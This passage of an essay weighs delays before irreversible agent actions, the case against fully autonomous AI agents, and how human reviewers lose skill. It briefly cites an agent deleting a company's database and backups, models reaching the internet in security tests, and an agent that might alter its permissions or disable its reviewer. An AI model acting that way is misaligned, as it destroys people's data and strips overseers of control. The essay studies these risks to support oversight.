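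Economists have a more precise argument for treating irreversible actions differently. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the value of preserving it is uncertain. Waiting keeps both options open, while development permanently rules out preservation. If better information may arrive later, a decision-maker should count the loss of that option as a cost of developing now, even if they are indifferent to risk.

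The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes to delete an old archive. Suppose deleting it now would save $300 in storage, and deleting it in a month would save $275. There is a 5% chance that someone will need the archive, which would then be worth $5,000, and the company will know within the month whether anyone does.

| Choice | Expected benefit compared with keeping the archive for good |
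|---|---|
| Delete now | $300 − 5% × $5,000 = $50 |
| Wait a month, then delete if nobody needs it | 95% × $275 = $261 |

Deleting now looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is worth $211 more. A company can get this benefit without a reviewer by making the agent move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. At PocketOS, a mandatory delay on deleting the database and backups would have given the founder time to cancel the deletion.

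The argument for delay depends on learning something in the meantime. If the company would know no more in a month, waiting would only add storage costs. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient runs out of medicine while waiting for an approval. The argument is therefore stronger for deletions than for urgent prescriptions.

Some limits also don't depend on expected loss. Accountability can be a reason to involve a person even where a machine makes fewer mistakes, as the discussion of European law showed.

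### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a fixed limit on autonomy itself. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their argument has five main premises:

1. **The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.** At the lowest of their five levels, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the highest, the model creates and runs new code.
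2. **Giving up control increases the risk to people.** Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness, and find several risks that grow with autonomy. For example, an agent with more access and less supervision can expose more private data.
3. **At the highest level, developers can no longer contain the risk.** At lower levels they control which code the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around the block.
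4. **Full autonomy has no clear benefit.** Agents under partial human control can provide the help that people want.
5. **Human judgement can prevent disasters.** In 1980, US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should build only agents that leave people some control. They consider the objection that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, but answer that such a system should also remain under some human control.

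The second premise is based on a review of research, products and news reports, not on measurements of harm at each level. The premise is plausible if everything else stays the same, but safeguards can change along with autonomy. Auto mode, for example, gives Claude Code more autonomy, yet its classifier outperformed human approval in Anthropic's experiment.

The fourth premise depends on what counts as full autonomy. The paper's summary table describes the highest level simply as a model that creates and runs new code. That would include ordinary coding agents, which have obvious benefits. The narrower definition, which mentions constraints, excludes a coding agent that can't leave an isolated environment. The premise is much more convincing under that definition.

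In the missile case, the people had independent evidence and enough time to compare it. Someone who sees a one-line command and an "approve" button may have neither. The case supports giving people good information and real authority over rare, serious decisions, but it is weak evidence about routine approvals.

The best reply to the argument builds on Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can let an agent work for days without approval and still decide in advance what it can affect, by restricting its network access, spending and permissions. On this view, developers should focus more on limiting what an agent can do and how much harm it can cause than on the number of approvals.

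Mitchell and colleagues could answer that such an agent isn't fully autonomous, because it remains within constraints that people set. That is fair, but it narrows their conclusion to agents that can escape those constraints. The narrower conclusion is hard to reject, because an agent that can change its own permissions or switch off its reviewer could reduce the detection rate to zero, and nobody could then put a reliable limit on the loss. The models in the security tests reached the internet through a setup mistake, without having to escape anything, so developers have to test that a constraint works as well as write it down.

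An approval button is also not enough to keep a person involved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a system takes over more work, and so become less able to step in when it fails. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on approvals that people gave without proper scrutiny.

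Much of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it doesn't establish how quickly people who review agents lose their skills. But it is a good reason to preserve those skills deliberately. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important decisions. A company could also have its engineers do some of the agent's work.

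The threshold would also become outdated if reviewers lost skill. If a reviewer's detection rate fell from 13.6% to 6.8%, review would be worth its cost only when the risk was above 1 in 340, instead of 1 in 680. A company that measured the rate only once would keep paying for reviews that no longer prevented enough harm to justify their cost.
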